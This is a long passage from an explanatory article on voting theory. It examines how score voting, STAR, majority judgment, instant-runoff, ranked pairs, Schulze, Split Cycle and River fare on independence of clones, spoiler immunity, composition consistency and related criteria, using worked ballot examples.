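B now wins, although 55 of the 100 voters rate both A and A' above B. This is vote splitting, and it can happen even when every voter is honest. The 27 voters gave A a 5 when A was the best candidate available. They prefer A' to B five times as strongly as they prefer A to B, so when A' enters and they spread their ratings over the same scale, A's rating falls.

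If the majority gave their second choice a 3, A would have 221 points and still lose, but if they gave it a 4, A would have 248 points and win.

Rescaling can also cause teaming. In the same two-candidate election, suppose B gains a clone B' whom everybody considers slightly worse than B. The 55 supporters of A now give B' the 0 and raise B to 1. B's total rises from 225 to 280, which beats A's 275. Electowiki gives this kind of example and concludes that score voting fails under either definition once voters rescale. That conclusion is too strong for exact copies, because a copy is neither a new favourite nor a new least favourite, so a voter who stretches their ratings in proportion will rate everyone as before.

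Other voting habits do make exact copies matter. Some models assume that people approve every candidate whom they like better than the average of those standing. Suppose 100 voters value three candidates as follows:

| Voters | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 0 | A and B |
| 35 | 0 | 2 | 10 | C |
| 25 | 0 | 10 | 0 | B |

B wins with 65 approvals. If A gains an exact copy, the average in the first group rises from 5.3 to 6.5, so those 40 voters stop approving B. A and its copy then tie for the win with 40 approvals each, against 35 for C and 25 for B.

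But this model of voters has little support. *Approval with Runoff* (Delemazure, Lang and colleagues, 2022) reports that Green-Armytage and Tideman used it in simulations without justifying it. In Van der Straeten and colleagues' empirical study of approval ballots, it fitted worse than other ways of setting the threshold. If voters instead approve everyone within a fixed distance of their own position, as in the simulations in *Approval with Runoff*, adding a copy would not change which of the other candidates they approve.

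The common claim that score voting passes is therefore correct about the count but incomplete as a prediction about elections. It holds for exact copies if voters rate on an absolute scale or stretch their ratings in proportion. It does not protect two candidates from the same party whom voters distinguish, which is the usual case. (The same assumption of fixed ratings underlies the claim that score voting escapes Arrow's theorem.)

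People who promote rated ballots do not expect voters to use an absolute scale. In *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*, Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023) describe stretching one's opinions to fit the 0 to 5 scale as voting "per the instructions". Their simulated STAR voters do so even when they have no information about who is likely to win.

### Majority judgment

Majority judgment, devised by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, elects the candidate with the highest median grade. Voters choose from verbal grades such as "good", "acceptable" and "poor". An exact copy of a candidate has the same grades and therefore the same median, so the method satisfies independence of clones for exact copies, except when a lottery decides between tied candidates.

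It fails for adjacent candidates, as three voters are enough to show. Numbers stand for the grades, with 5 the best:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| A' | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

B beats A, but A' beats B. As under score voting, grades are fixed, so A' can win only through its own grades and cannot help or hurt A.

Verbal grades make the assumption of fixed ratings more believable. When a better candidate enters, a voter who considers A "good" has less reason to change that grade than a voter who was told to give their favourite a 5. But a voter who wants to influence the result can still grade a rival "poor" because of who else is standing.

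### How a copy wins under STAR

STAR stands for "Score Then Automatic Runoff". Voters give each candidate zero to five stars, and the two candidates with the highest totals become the finalists. Each ballot then counts as one vote for whichever finalist the voter rated higher, or as "no preference" if the voter rated them equally. Wolk and colleagues date the method to 2014.

The runoff is meant to correct two weaknesses of score voting. According to STAR Voting's Q&A page, score voting gives less power to voters who give all the leading candidates low scores, and it encourages voters to use only the highest and lowest scores. In the runoff, a one-star difference between a voter's scores for the two finalists counts as much as a five-star difference.

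The runoff also makes the method fail for exact copies. Suppose 100 voters cast these ballots:

| Voters | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 4 | 5 |
| 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 445 | 275 |

B wins the runoff by 55 votes to 45. If an exact copy of A, called A', enters the election, A and A' have 445 points each and take both places in the runoff. One of them wins, and B comes third even though a majority prefers B to either of them.

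With only two candidates, the 55 supporters of B would have been told to give A a 0, because A is their last choice. Adding a third candidate whom all 100 voters rate 0 makes the ballots realistic without changing the result.

Electowiki points out that whenever the runoff winner is not the candidate with the highest total score, copying the highest scorer changes the result. The converse also holds, apart from ties. If the highest scorer wins the runoff, copying that candidate leaves one of the two as the winner, a copy of the other finalist also loses to the highest scorer, and a copy of anyone else never reaches the runoff. STAR therefore differs from score voting only in elections where adding an exact copy of the score winner would make STAR elect the score winner or the copy.

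The second candidate does not have to be an exact copy, so a party could use a noticeably weaker running mate. In the example, A' needs only to beat B's 275 points to reach the runoff. If B's supporters gave A' a 2 and A's supporters gave A' a 4, A' would have 290 points, and A would win the runoff unanimously.

The party also risks nothing if ratings stay fixed. When no voter rates an outsider between the clones or level with them, both clones would get the same result against any outsider in a runoff. A clone that takes the original's place in the runoff will therefore win whenever the original would have won. A party that does not know whether its candidate would win the runoff can nominate a second one as insurance. Unlike under Borda, a third or fourth clone adds nothing, because the runoff has only two places.

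### What the runoff repairs

The same runoff protects STAR against some failures of score voting. In the five-voter example, A' and B reach the runoff, and B wins by three votes to two, as B would have won without A'. In the election where 55 voters divide between A and A', B leads with 225 points and A reaches the runoff with 167. All 55 rate A above B, so A wins.

If B also has an exact copy, B', the two receive 225 points each and take both places in the runoff. The minority of 45 voters then wins, although the majority rated both candidates 0. The majority has lost through a divided vote and the minority has gained from a copy, even though the ballots use the full scale.

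In *Approval with Runoff*, Delemazure and colleagues study the same difficulty for approval ballots. Voters in their model also rank the candidates, and clones must have the same approvals and be adjacent in every ranking. The simplest rule, which sends the two most approved candidates to the runoff, is not independent of clones. Suppose one voter approves only A, while two others approve both A and B but prefer B. A has three approvals and B has two, and B wins the runoff by two votes to one. If a clone of A is added, A and its clone have three approvals each and take both places in the runoff, so B can no longer win.

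Choosing the pair of finalists that maximizes the number of voters who approve at least one of them could avoid this. A copy of the first finalist adds no new voters to that count, so it usually isn't chosen as the second. But this rule is not monotone, and it still fails in the three-voter example, because every voter approves A and all pairs containing A are therefore tied.

Delemazure and colleagues prove that the problem has no complete solution. No rule that picks two finalists from approvals alone can pass for all such clones and also be Pareto-efficient. Here, Pareto efficiency means that a candidate cannot win if every voter prefers some rival and at least one voter approves the rival but not the candidate. The proof has three steps:

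1. In the three-voter example with the copy A', B must still win. B must therefore be able to reach the runoff against one of the copies, say A.
2. Keep the approvals the same, but let the two voters who prefer B to A now rank A' first, B second and A third. The possible finalists do not change, because they depend only on approvals, and B still beats A by two to one.
3. B can therefore win, although all three voters prefer A' to B and one of them approves A' but not B. This violates Pareto efficiency.

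They also show that no rule of this kind that treats all voters equally and all candidates equally can be both monotone and independent of clones, even if we exclude elections in which one candidate is approved by everyone who approves anybody. These theorems do not apply directly to STAR, which uses the same scores to choose the finalists and decide the runoff, but they do show that STAR's problem is not limited to six-grade scales.

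### How STAR's advocates respond

Advocates of STAR mainly respond to a different criticism, that similar candidates split the vote. Equal Vote, an American organisation that promotes the method, says that methods "effectively eliminate vote-splitting" if they count all ballot data and allow equal ratings. Wolk and colleagues base a similar claim on what they call the Equality Criterion, which requires every possible vote to have an opposite vote that would cancel it out.

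An example with two parties illustrates the criterion. One has 51% of voters and several candidates, and the other has 49% and a single candidate. Under approval, score or STAR voting, the majority can give all its candidates full support and be sure of winning, even if nobody knows which of them is strongest. Under plurality, it has no such option.

The argument shows that the majority has a safe way to vote, but its members may not use it. They would have to give all their own candidates the same score, whereas STAR's instructions encourage them to score candidates differently if they prefer one to another. Wolk and colleagues themselves say that the runoff gives voters a reason to use intermediate scores.

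The Equality Criterion does not address teaming either, and its results are nearly the opposite of those for independence of clones. Instant-runoff voting is independent of clones but reportedly fails the Equality Criterion, while STAR and a version of minimax reportedly pass it but are not independent of clones. Plurality fails both criteria.

STAR Voting's page comes closer to answering this criticism in its discussion of ballots that rate both finalists equally. In its example, a voter gave high scores to Carmen and David, and both reached the runoff. That voter would get "a winner they liked" whichever of them won. The same could be said of the 55 supporters of B in the first STAR example, who gave A four stars. Anyone who thinks the candidate with the highest total score is the best should even welcome the change of winner from B to A.

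But this reply abandons the purpose of the runoff, which the same page says is to elect a candidate whom a majority prefers. If the finalists are exact copies, nobody prefers one to the other, and the majority's preference for B never counts. The reply also offers nothing to the 55 voters in the later example who gave both B and B' no stars.

Voters who anticipate the problem can counter it. In the first example, 43 of B's 55 supporters could lower A' from 4 stars to 0, which would leave A' with 273 points and put B in the runoff. They would have to agree on which copy to mark down and misstate their opinions, although STAR Voting's page tells voters that honest scores are safe.

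### How often this might happen

Wolk and colleagues object to judging methods by pass-or-fail criteria at all. They would ask how often a method fails and how much harm the failure does, and they use simulated elections to find out. That is a reasonable standard for STAR, which fails only when the candidate who leads on points would lose the runoff and a second candidate scores high enough to take the other runoff place.

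Equal Vote, which advocates STAR, quotes published results in *Peer Reviewed Research* on how well STAR represents voters and what incentives it gives candidates, but none on how often an added clone changes the winner. The closest figures come from simulations by Darlington (2018), in which STAR failed to elect the Condorcet winner in 19% of trials and instant-runoff voting in 48%. Equal Vote warns that these trials were far more competitive than real elections. The trials also kept the list of candidates fixed, so they do not measure what a party could gain by adding a candidate.

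Equal Vote also cites a study of the 2022 Alaska election by Clelland (2023), who concludes that Begich, the Condorcet winner, would almost certainly have won under STAR. Instant-runoff voting eliminated him, even though it is independent of clones, because he and Palin were not clones. STAR may therefore avoid a spoiler that instant-runoff voting does not. This result does not show whether STAR would do as well if parties chose their nominees with STAR in mind. A useful first step would be to estimate how often the leader on points loses the runoff, because an exact copy can change the result only in those elections.

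## Related criteria: irrelevant, dominated and spoiling candidates

In Alaska, Nick Begich lost an instant-runoff election that he would have won if Sarah Palin had not run. This did not violate independence of clones, because Begich and Palin were not clones. Other criteria limit the effect of losing candidates whether or not they resemble other candidates. One of these, independence of losers, is stronger than independence of clones, at least for neutral methods with a single winner. For most of the others, a method can satisfy the criterion and fail independence of clones, or the reverse.

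### Two conditions with one name

The economist Kenneth Arrow made independence of irrelevant alternatives famous in 1951. *A modified version of Arrow's IIA condition* (Maskin, 2020) states Arrow's condition as the requirement that the collective preference between x and y depend only on how each person ranks x against y, not on where anyone places a third candidate. Arrow's condition compares two profiles with the same candidates and different ballots, and it applies to methods that rank all the candidates instead of only naming a winner.

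Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no method that accepts every possible set of rankings can meet this condition along with two others. One requires x to rank above y if every voter prefers x to y. The other rules out a dictator, meaning a voter whose preferences always prevail.

Many writers use the same name for a different condition, independence of losers, which requires a winner to still win after some losing candidates leave the ballot and voters keep the same order among the remaining candidates. Dasgupta and Maskin (2019), in *Elections and Strategic Voting*, trace this condition to a 1950 paper by the mathematician John Nash.

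Neither condition implies the other. Suppose Ann's ballot determines the whole result when at least three candidates stand, and Bob's ballot determines it when only two do. For any fixed list of candidates, the result is one person's ranking, so Arrow's condition holds. But the winner can change when a loser's withdrawal leaves only two candidates. Now suppose a method elects Ann's favourite and orders everyone else by Borda score. Removing a loser never changes the winner, but the order of two losers can depend on where voters rank a third candidate, so Arrow's condition fails.

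Arrow's own arguments mixed the two, as Holliday and Pacuit discuss in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020). In one passage, he imagines that a candidate dies after people have voted, and argues that officials should strike the name from every ballot and count the rest as usual. In another, two voters submit the ranking xyzw and a third submits zwxy. Under the Borda count, x wins with seven points to z's five, but if y is removed, x and z tie with four points each. Both passages are about removing a candidate, which Arrow's official condition does not cover. Some critics concluded that he had confused that condition with one on removals. Holliday and Pacuit suggest that he may have had in mind a broader condition covering changes to both the ballots and the candidates.

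In the Borda example, all three voters rank y directly below x, which makes x and y clones. The outsider z shares the win only when y is absent, so Arrow's example also shows that the Borda count violates the much weaker requirement of independence of clones.

### Why majority rule conflicts with independence of losers

With the three ballots abc, bca and cab, removing some losing candidate changes the winner under any method that follows the majority between two candidates. Suppose the method elects a, perhaps after breaking a tie. Two of the three voters prefer c to a, so c wins if b leaves. Similarly, if the method elects b, a wins when c leaves, and if it elects c, b wins when a leaves.

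A method can avoid this by electing the whole Smith set, since all three candidates then tie and there is no loser to remove. This method is independent of losers on every profile, because removing a candidate from outside the Smith set leaves the set unchanged. Holliday and Pacuit therefore use a stronger condition, under which every candidate who wins or shares a win must still do so when any other candidates leave. If b leaves the three-way tie, a loses to c and no longer shares the win. No method that elects the majority's choice between two candidates can satisfy this condition, even if it allows ties.

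Independence of clones avoids the conflict because no two of these candidates are clones, so the criterion does not restrict what happens when one of them leaves. When a cycle does contain clones, removing one of them does not change the majorities between each outsider and the remaining clones.

The conflict disappears when majority preferences cannot form a cycle. This is the case, for example, if all voters rank the candidates by distance from their own position on a left-right line. Electing the Condorcet winner is then independent of losers. More generally, Dasgupta and Maskin report that if any method satisfies independence of losers and five basic conditions on some restricted range of preferences, electing the Condorcet winner also satisfies them on that range.

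Holliday and Pacuit argue that both versions of the condition require the wrong thing. Their example can start from the ballots abc, bac and cab. Here a beats both rivals, so a should rank above b. Now the second voter moves c above a and votes bca. No voter has changed the order of a and b, so Arrow's condition requires a to stay above b. But the ballots now form the symmetrical cycle, in which a method that treats all voters equally and all candidates equally must declare a three-way tie. Holliday and Pacuit conclude that whether a majority for a over b is large enough to count as a defeat can reasonably depend on the rest of the election.

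Holliday and Pacuit propose Coherent IIA, a weaker form of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). It requires that if x defeats y, x must still defeat y after any change that keeps each voter's ranking of x and y the same and only removes other candidates or reduces the margins in other pairwise contests. Such changes cannot create or strengthen a cycle. They prove that Split Cycle leaves the fewest candidates undefeated among all definitions of defeat that satisfy Coherent IIA and five more basic conditions.

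### From independence of losers to independence of clones

For a neutral method that always elects exactly one candidate, independence of losers implies independence of clones. Neutrality must also apply between elections with different candidates, so if y replaces x on every ballot, y gets the result that x would have had.

1. If x was losing, independence of losers says that the winner stays the same. Both conditions of independence of clones then hold.
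2. If x was winning, consider what happens if all the other clones leave instead. They are losers, so x still wins against the outsiders.
3. Let y be one of those other clones. Every voter ranks y in the same position relative to the outsiders as x. By neutrality, y would also win as the only clone facing them.
4. Now remove only x from the full election. If an outsider won, that outsider would still win after all the remaining clones except y left, since they would be losers. This contradicts step 3, so one of the remaining clones must win.

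The argument needs both neutrality and the absence of ties. A method that always elects the oldest candidate is independent of losers but not neutral. If the oldest candidate has a young clone and withdraws, the win can pass to a candidate outside the clone set. Another method follows the majority when there are two candidates and declares everybody tied when there are three or more. It has losers only in two-candidate elections, so it is trivially independent of losers. But if b beats a and then gains a clone, a moves from losing to sharing the win.

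Independence of clones does not imply independence of losers, because instant-runoff voting satisfies only the first. No method that follows majority rule and resolves every cycle can be independent of losers. The remaining criteria in this family therefore require a method to ignore only certain losers, and they differ in which ones.

### Losers outside the Smith set

Independence of Smith-dominated alternatives requires that removing a candidate from outside the Smith set not change the winners. The candidates in a three-way cycle all belong to the Smith set, so the criterion never applies to them and is therefore compatible with majority rule.

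The condition also implies that every winner comes from the Smith set, because we can remove the candidates outside it one at a time, without changing the winners, until only its members remain. A Condorcet winner must therefore win alone. Among methods that always elect from the Smith set, independence of losers is the stronger condition, because everyone outside the set is a loser.

Döring and colleagues prove that River passes this criterion. Ranked pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle also pass. These methods resolve cycles by comparing chains of wins. No candidate outside the Smith set beats a candidate inside it, so a chain that leaves the set cannot return. A candidate outside the set therefore cannot affect how these methods resolve a cycle inside it.

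Independence of Smith-dominated alternatives and independence of clones do not imply each other. Copeland's method satisfies the first, because each member of the Smith set gains exactly one win from every candidate outside it, but fails the second. Instant-runoff voting is independent of clones but not of Smith-dominated alternatives, since it can fail to elect a Condorcet winner.

The hybrids of Condorcet methods and instant-runoff voting are all independent of clones, but only some of them pass this test. In the earlier example where they elect different candidates, d is outside the Smith set. Woodall's and Benham's methods elect b when d runs and a when d does not, so they fail. Smith-AV and Tideman's method pass because they begin by removing everyone outside the Smith set.

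### Losers whom everyone ranks below a rival

A candidate is Pareto-dominated if there is another candidate whom every voter ranks higher. Independence of Pareto-dominated alternatives requires that removing such a candidate not change the winners. Döring and colleagues point out that these candidates are easy to produce, because anyone can copy an existing option and make it worse in every respect.

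They prove that River passes and that ranked pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle fail. A profile with 22 voters shows the difference:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 7 | dbac |
| 7 | bacd |
| 4 | cdba |
| 1 | cbda |
| 1 | bdac |
| 1 | dcba |
| 1 | bcad |

All 22 voters rank b above a. The table lists the wins by size and what each method does with them when all four candidates stand:

| Win | Margin | Ranked pairs | River |
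|---|---|---|---|
| b over a | 22 | Keeps | Keeps |
| b over c | 10 | Keeps | Keeps |
| a over c | 8 | Keeps | Skips, since c has already lost |
| d over a | 6 | Keeps | Skips, since a has already lost |
| c over d | 4 | Skips, since it closes a cycle | Keeps |
| d over b | 2 | Keeps | Skips, since it closes a cycle |
| Winner | | d | b |

If a leaves, ranked pairs keeps the wins of b over c and c over d, skips d's win over b, and elects b. River elects b with or without a. Split Cycle elects b alone without a, but b and d tie when a stands. The Schulze method also elects b in both cases, but Döring and colleagues give a different, five-candidate example in which its winner changes from c to d.

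Only three of the 22 voters rank anyone between b and a. If nobody did, the two would be clones, and a's presence could not make b lose under ranked pairs. So d's supporters could gain by nominating an inferior version of their opponent, even though ranked pairs is independent of clones.

River passes because it never keeps a win by a dominated candidate. Suppose that everyone ranks y above x and that no two margins are equal. Then y's win over x is the largest of all, so River keeps it first. Suppose x also beats some third candidate z. Anyone who ranks x above z must rank y above z as well, so y beats z by even more and River considers that win earlier. There are two possibilities:

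- River keeps y's win over z, or z has already lost to somebody else. Either way, z has a loss by the time River reaches x's win, so River skips it.
- River skips y's win because a chain of kept wins already leads from z to y. Together with y's win over x, that chain would make x's win over z close a cycle, so River skips it too.

Since x never has a win that counts, removing x changes nothing else. If some margins are equal, River needs a suitable tiebreaker, such as one voter's ballot.

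Among simpler methods, plurality and instant-runoff voting pass because no voter ranks a dominated candidate first, so that candidate has no votes to take from others or transfer to them. Minimax also passes, because the dominating candidate beats every third candidate by at least as much as the dominated one does. Borda and Copeland's method fail because a dominated candidate can add points or wins to some rivals and not to others. Neither this criterion nor independence of clones implies the other, since plurality passes only this criterion and ranked pairs passes only independence of clones.

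### Removing only the first or the last candidate

Local independence of irrelevant alternatives applies to methods that rank all the candidates. It requires that if the first or last candidate in the ranking leaves, the order of the others stays the same. Suppose a method produces the ranking abc in the three-way cycle. The majority for c over a would reverse their order only if b left, and the criterion doesn't cover that removal because b is neither first nor last. Majority rule can therefore satisfy the criterion.

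Under this criterion, we can remove candidates from the top and bottom of the ranking until any two neighbours remain, without changing their order. If the method follows the majority between two candidates, each candidate in the ranking must therefore beat or tie with the next one.

The Schulze method does not guarantee this. In the earlier four-candidate example that compared ranked pairs, River and Split Cycle, Schulze ranks the candidates dabc. Removing c, who finishes last, changes the winner from d to a, because a beats both b and d.

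Ranked pairs gives the ranking adbc and passes the test, at least when no two margins are equal. The candidate who finishes last has no locked-in wins, so no chain of locked-in wins can pass through that candidate. Removing the last candidate therefore cannot change which other wins the method ignores. The same argument applies to the first candidate, who has no locked-in losses.

Kemeny's method also passes. It chooses the ranking with the highest score, so the candidates above the last one must already be in their highest-scoring order. Otherwise, reordering them would raise the score of the whole ranking. Kemeny's method is not independent of clones, while Schulze is, so neither criterion implies the other.

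### Burlington and immunity to spoilers

In Burlington's 2009 mayoral election, the Progressive Bob Kiss won under instant-runoff voting. Majorities preferred the Democrat, Andy Montroll, both to Kiss and to the Republican, Kurt Wright. Holliday and Pacuit use a simplified version with 100 voters, in which p is the Progressive, d the Democrat and r the Republican:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 37 | rdp |
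| 29 | dpr |
| 34 | pdr |

Candidate d has the fewest first places and drops out, and p then beats r by 63 votes to 37. If r had not stood, d would have beaten p by 66 to 34. The Democrat (d) therefore loses because the Republican (r) stood, although d beats r head to head by 63 to 37.

Independence of clones does not prevent this, because r is not a clone of either d or p. Voters rank p between r and d on 29 ballots, and d between r and p on the other 71. The only clones in the simplified election are d and p, since no voter ranks r between them. One of them wins whether one or both run, as the criterion requires. Composition consistency is the criterion that addresses which of the two wins.

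Holliday and Pacuit propose a criterion, immunity to spoilers, that covers such cases. It requires that a candidate *a* who would win without *b* still win when *b* joins, provided that more voters prefer *a* to *b* than prefer *b* to *a* and that *b* does not win. In Burlington, *a* is the Democrat and *b* is the Republican. Instant-runoff voting also violated this criterion in Alaska, because Begich would have beaten Palin head to head.

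For a method with a single winner, immunity to spoilers follows from independence of losers. Suppose a wins without b. If b joins and loses, removing b must not change the winner, so a must also win with b present. Holliday and Pacuit impose this requirement only when a beats b head-to-head.

They consider two broader definitions of a spoiler. The first counts b as a spoiler whenever a would win without b but neither of them wins when b stands. The second also requires that most voters who prefer b to the actual winner prefer a to that winner. To show why a method should not prevent every such effect, they describe a cycle in which a beats c by one vote, b beats a by a larger margin, and c beats b by the largest margin. They think c should win because c's only defeat is the smallest of the three, but a would win without b. In their example, everyone who prefers b to c also prefers a to c,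 so b is a spoiler under both definitions.

Unlike in Burlington, b beats a. When b enters, voters reveal a majority against a that is larger than a's majority over c, and a method can reasonably take that larger majority into account. A candidate who loses to a gives no such reason to reject a. This argument will not persuade someone who thinks a losing candidate should never affect the result, but that person would have to give up majority rule between two candidates or leave cycles unresolved.

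Immunity to spoilers also requires less unanimity than independence of clones. It would still apply in the Florida example if some voters ranked Bush between Gore and Nader, because it requires only that more voters prefer Gore to Nader than Nader to Gore.

### Which methods are immune

Instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs and Schulze are all independent of clones, but none of them is immune to spoilers. Holliday and Pacuit show this for ranked pairs with an election in which e joins four other candidates. No two wins need be equal, and the table lists them from largest to smallest:

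| Win | Without e | With e |
|---|---|---|
| c over e | – | Locks in |
| e over b | – | Locks in |
| a over b | Locks in | Locks in |
| b over c | Locks in | Ignores |
| c over d | Locks in | Locks in |
| d over a | Ignores | Locks in |
| e over d | – | Locks in |
| a over e | – | Ignores |
| d over b | Ignores | Locks in |
| c over a | Ignores | Locks in |
| Winner | a | c |

The method elects a without e and c with e, even though a beats e. The large wins of c over e and e over b lead it to ignore b's win over c, which was c's only defeat. River gives the same two results, so it fails the same test. Holliday and Pacuit give an example for Schulze in which a, b and c share the win without e, but d wins alone with e, even though both a and b beat e.

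Split Cycle satisfies this criterion. If a beats b head-to-head, then b cannot defeat a. The other candidates' margins over a stay the same when b enters, and b can only add new cycles, which may cause Split Cycle to discard more pairwise wins but never to restore one. So if a was undefeated before b entered, a remains undefeated. This argument does not depend on whether b wins, so Split Cycle also satisfies a stronger condition that Holliday and Pacuit call stability for winners: if a wins without b and beats b head-to-head, then a still wins when b enters.

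In simulated seven-candidate profiles where Schulze elects fewer candidates than Split Cycle, Schulze violated stability for winners more than half the time. Ranked pairs violated it in around 85% of the corresponding profiles with six or seven candidates. These figures cover only profiles where the methods disagree, so they do not measure how often a spoiler would change a typical election.

Holliday and Pacuit prove that a method that satisfies stability for winners and one other weak condition cannot always allow a single extra ballot to break a tie. Under such a method, the share of profiles with ties also cannot shrink to zero as the number of voters grows.

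The next table compares nine methods on four of the criteria, leaving aside complications from equal margins and other ties during the count:

| Method | Clones | Smith-dominated | Pareto-dominated | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Borda | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Instant-runoff | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Copeland | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
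| Minimax | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Ranked pairs | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Schulze | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Split Cycle | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| River | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

None of the nine methods passes all four tests. River and Split Cycle each pass three, so choosing between them depends partly on which kind of losing candidate seems more dangerous. River protects against a copy of an existing candidate that everyone ranks below the original. Split Cycle protects a candidate against any newcomer whom that candidate beats.

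### Maskin's weaker version of Arrow's condition

The economist Eric Maskin also thinks Arrow's condition is too strong, but he weakens it differently. His condition in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024) requires the collective ranking of x and y to stay the same between two profiles if each voter keeps x and y in the same order and keeps the same number of other candidates between them. An earlier version, from his 2020 paper, required the same candidates between x and y, not just the same number.

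Maskin wants to prevent vote splitting while letting a method respond to how strongly people prefer one candidate to another. He illustrates vote splitting with the Republican presidential primaries of 2016:

| Share of voters | Ballots with Rubio splitting the vote | Ballots without the split |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump, Kasich, Rubio | Trump, Kasich, Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio, Kasich, Trump | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |
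| 35% | Kasich, Trump, Rubio | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |

Plurality elects Trump on the first set of ballots and Kasich on the second. No voter changes their order of Trump and Kasich, and no voter ranks Rubio between them on either set. Maskin's condition therefore requires the same collective order of Trump and Kasich on both sets, so plurality violates it. Runoff methods violate it in a similar example.

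His other example concerns strength of preference. Suppose 45% of voters rank the candidates xzy and 55% rank them yxz. Per 100 voters, the Borda scores are 145 for x, 110 for y and 45 for z. If the first group votes xyz instead, y moves ahead of x by 155 to 145. This violates Arrow's condition, because nobody has changed their order of x and y. Maskin allows it, since z's original place between x and y suggests that the first group strongly prefers x to y. The Borda count always meets his condition, because the points that a ballot adds to x's lead over y depend only on how many candidates it ranks between them.

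However, x and z are clones in this example, and every voter prefers x to z. Without z, y beats x by 55 votes to 45, but when z stands, Borda elects x. This is teaming, and Dasgupta and Maskin use the same ballots to show that Borda is not independent of losers.

Maskin's condition addresses vote splitting but does not prevent this kind of teaming, because of how he defines a spoiler. Like Arrow, he keeps the list of candidates fixed, so he represents a candidate who does not run as one whom all voters rank last. A spoiler is then a candidate who changes the result when some voters move that candidate from last place to first. In the example, z moves from last place to second on 45% of the ballots and to first on none, so z is not a spoiler under this definition.

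Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only method of ranking candidates that satisfies his condition along with several standard ones, including equal treatment of voters and of candidates. His proof treats the electorate as a continuum and assumes that small changes in the shares of voters do not make the result jump. When some of these assumptions are dropped, whether Borda is the only such method depends on the number of candidates. Gendler (2024) shows in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* that with three candidates, methods far from Borda can also satisfy the condition. But *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves that with four or more candidates and a finite number of voters, only Borda satisfies it together with equal treatment and the rule that a unanimous preference must prevail.

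Since Borda is not independent of clones, no method that ranks four or more candidates under these conditions can satisfy both Maskin's requirement and independence of clones. Holliday and Pacuit add that Maskin's requirement is neither necessary nor sufficient for preventing spoilers. Split Cycle violates it but is independent of clones and immune to spoilers, while Borda satisfies it and has neither property.

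## Composition consistency: which of the clones should win

Independence of clones does not restrict which clone wins, so instant-runoff voting can satisfy it and still elect a1 in the twelve-voter profile, although nine voters prefer a2. The three voters who prefer a1 all rank it first, while seven of the nine who prefer a2 rank b or c first. Instant-runoff voting eliminates a2 before it counts those seven voters' preference for a2 over a1.

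Laffond, Lainé and Laslier proposed a stronger requirement, composition consistency, in their 1996 work on projects with several variants. A method that meets it picks the best clone set and then the best member of that set, as if in two separate elections.

### Two elections in one

To apply the test, divide the candidates into groups, each of which is either a clone set or a single candidate. Then hold two rounds of elections:

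1. Replace each group with one candidate on every ballot, and run the method on the groups.
2. Run the method again among the members of each winning group, using all the ballots.

A method is composition consistent if this two-stage procedure produces the same winners as running the method once on the original ballots, for every profile and every way of dividing its candidates into groups of clones. Let V(s) again be the set of winners in profile s, let s* be the profile with each group collapsed into one candidate, and let s|K be the ballots restricted to the members of group K. Then V(s) must equal the union of V(s|K) over all groups K in V(s*).

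In the twelve-voter profile, collapsing a1 and a2 into a group A restores the original three-candidate cycle, in which instant-runoff voting elects A. Within the group, a2 beats a1 by nine to three. Choosing first the group and then the candidate within it therefore elects a2, but a single instant-runoff count of all four candidates elects a1, so instant-runoff voting fails composition consistency.

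The four hybrids of Condorcet methods and instant-runoff voting fail on the same ballots. All four candidates belong to the Smith set, so the hybrids eliminate a2, then c, and elect a1.

Berker and colleagues interpret the criterion in terms of party primaries. Under a composition-consistent method, the ballot could list parties, and the winning party could hold its primary afterwards, without changing which candidate wins. Under instant-runoff voting, the result can depend on whether the party holds a primary.

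This comparison assumes that everybody votes in the primary. Of the five voters who rank the a group first, three prefer a1, so a primary open only to them would nominate a1, who also wins under instant-runoff voting. Someone who thinks a party's own supporters should choose its candidate may see nothing wrong with that result. Composition consistency gives the supporters of b and c an equal say in which a candidate wins, which is easier to defend if the winner will govern them too.

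### Why it implies independence of clones

Suppose a belongs to a clone set K, and that K is treated as one group and every other candidate as a group of one. Removing a from K doesn't change the collapsed ballots, apart from the group's name, because each voter ranks the group in the same place however many members it has.

Composition consistency includes neutrality, so the name used for K makes no difference. The same outsiders win the contest between groups with or without a, and K wins it in both cases or in neither. The later contest only chooses among K's members. Both conditions of independence of clones follow.

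The converse is false, as instant-runoff voting shows. Berker and colleagues state the relationship explicitly because research on the two criteria had developed largely separately. Laffond and his co-authors were apparently unaware of Tideman's paper, and many later authors called the criteria similar or related without noting that one implies the other.

### How Schulze and Split Cycle fail

Berker and colleagues use 15 voters to show that two Condorcet methods also fail:

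| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 6 | a1, a2, b, c |
| 5 | c, a2, a1, b |
| 2 | b, c, a1, a2 |
| 2 | b, c, a2, a1 |

The clones a1 and a2 each beat b by 7 votes, b beats c by 5, and c beats each clone by 3. Clone a1 beats a2 by eight votes to seven. If the clones are merged into one candidate, both methods elect it, because its loss to c is the smallest in the cycle. Composition consistency therefore requires a1 to win alone, but both methods declare a tie between a1 and a2.

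The Schulze method compares the strongest chains between the clones. The chains a2 → b → c → a1 and a1 → b → c → a2 both have a strength of 3. Both are stronger than a1's direct win over a2, which is by only 1, so that win doesn't count. Split Cycle discards the same win because it is the smallest in the cycle a1 → a2 → b → c → a1.

These failures are milder than that of instant-runoff voting. Under Schulze, the strongest chain that leaves the clone set and returns is equally strong for every pair of clones, so it can cancel one clone's lead over another but cannot reverse it. Under Split Cycle, candidates outside the set can only make the method discard more of the clones' wins over one another. So if the clone set wins, the clone that should win is among the winners. But the tie must still be broken, and Tideman's random ballot would elect a2 with probability 7/15.

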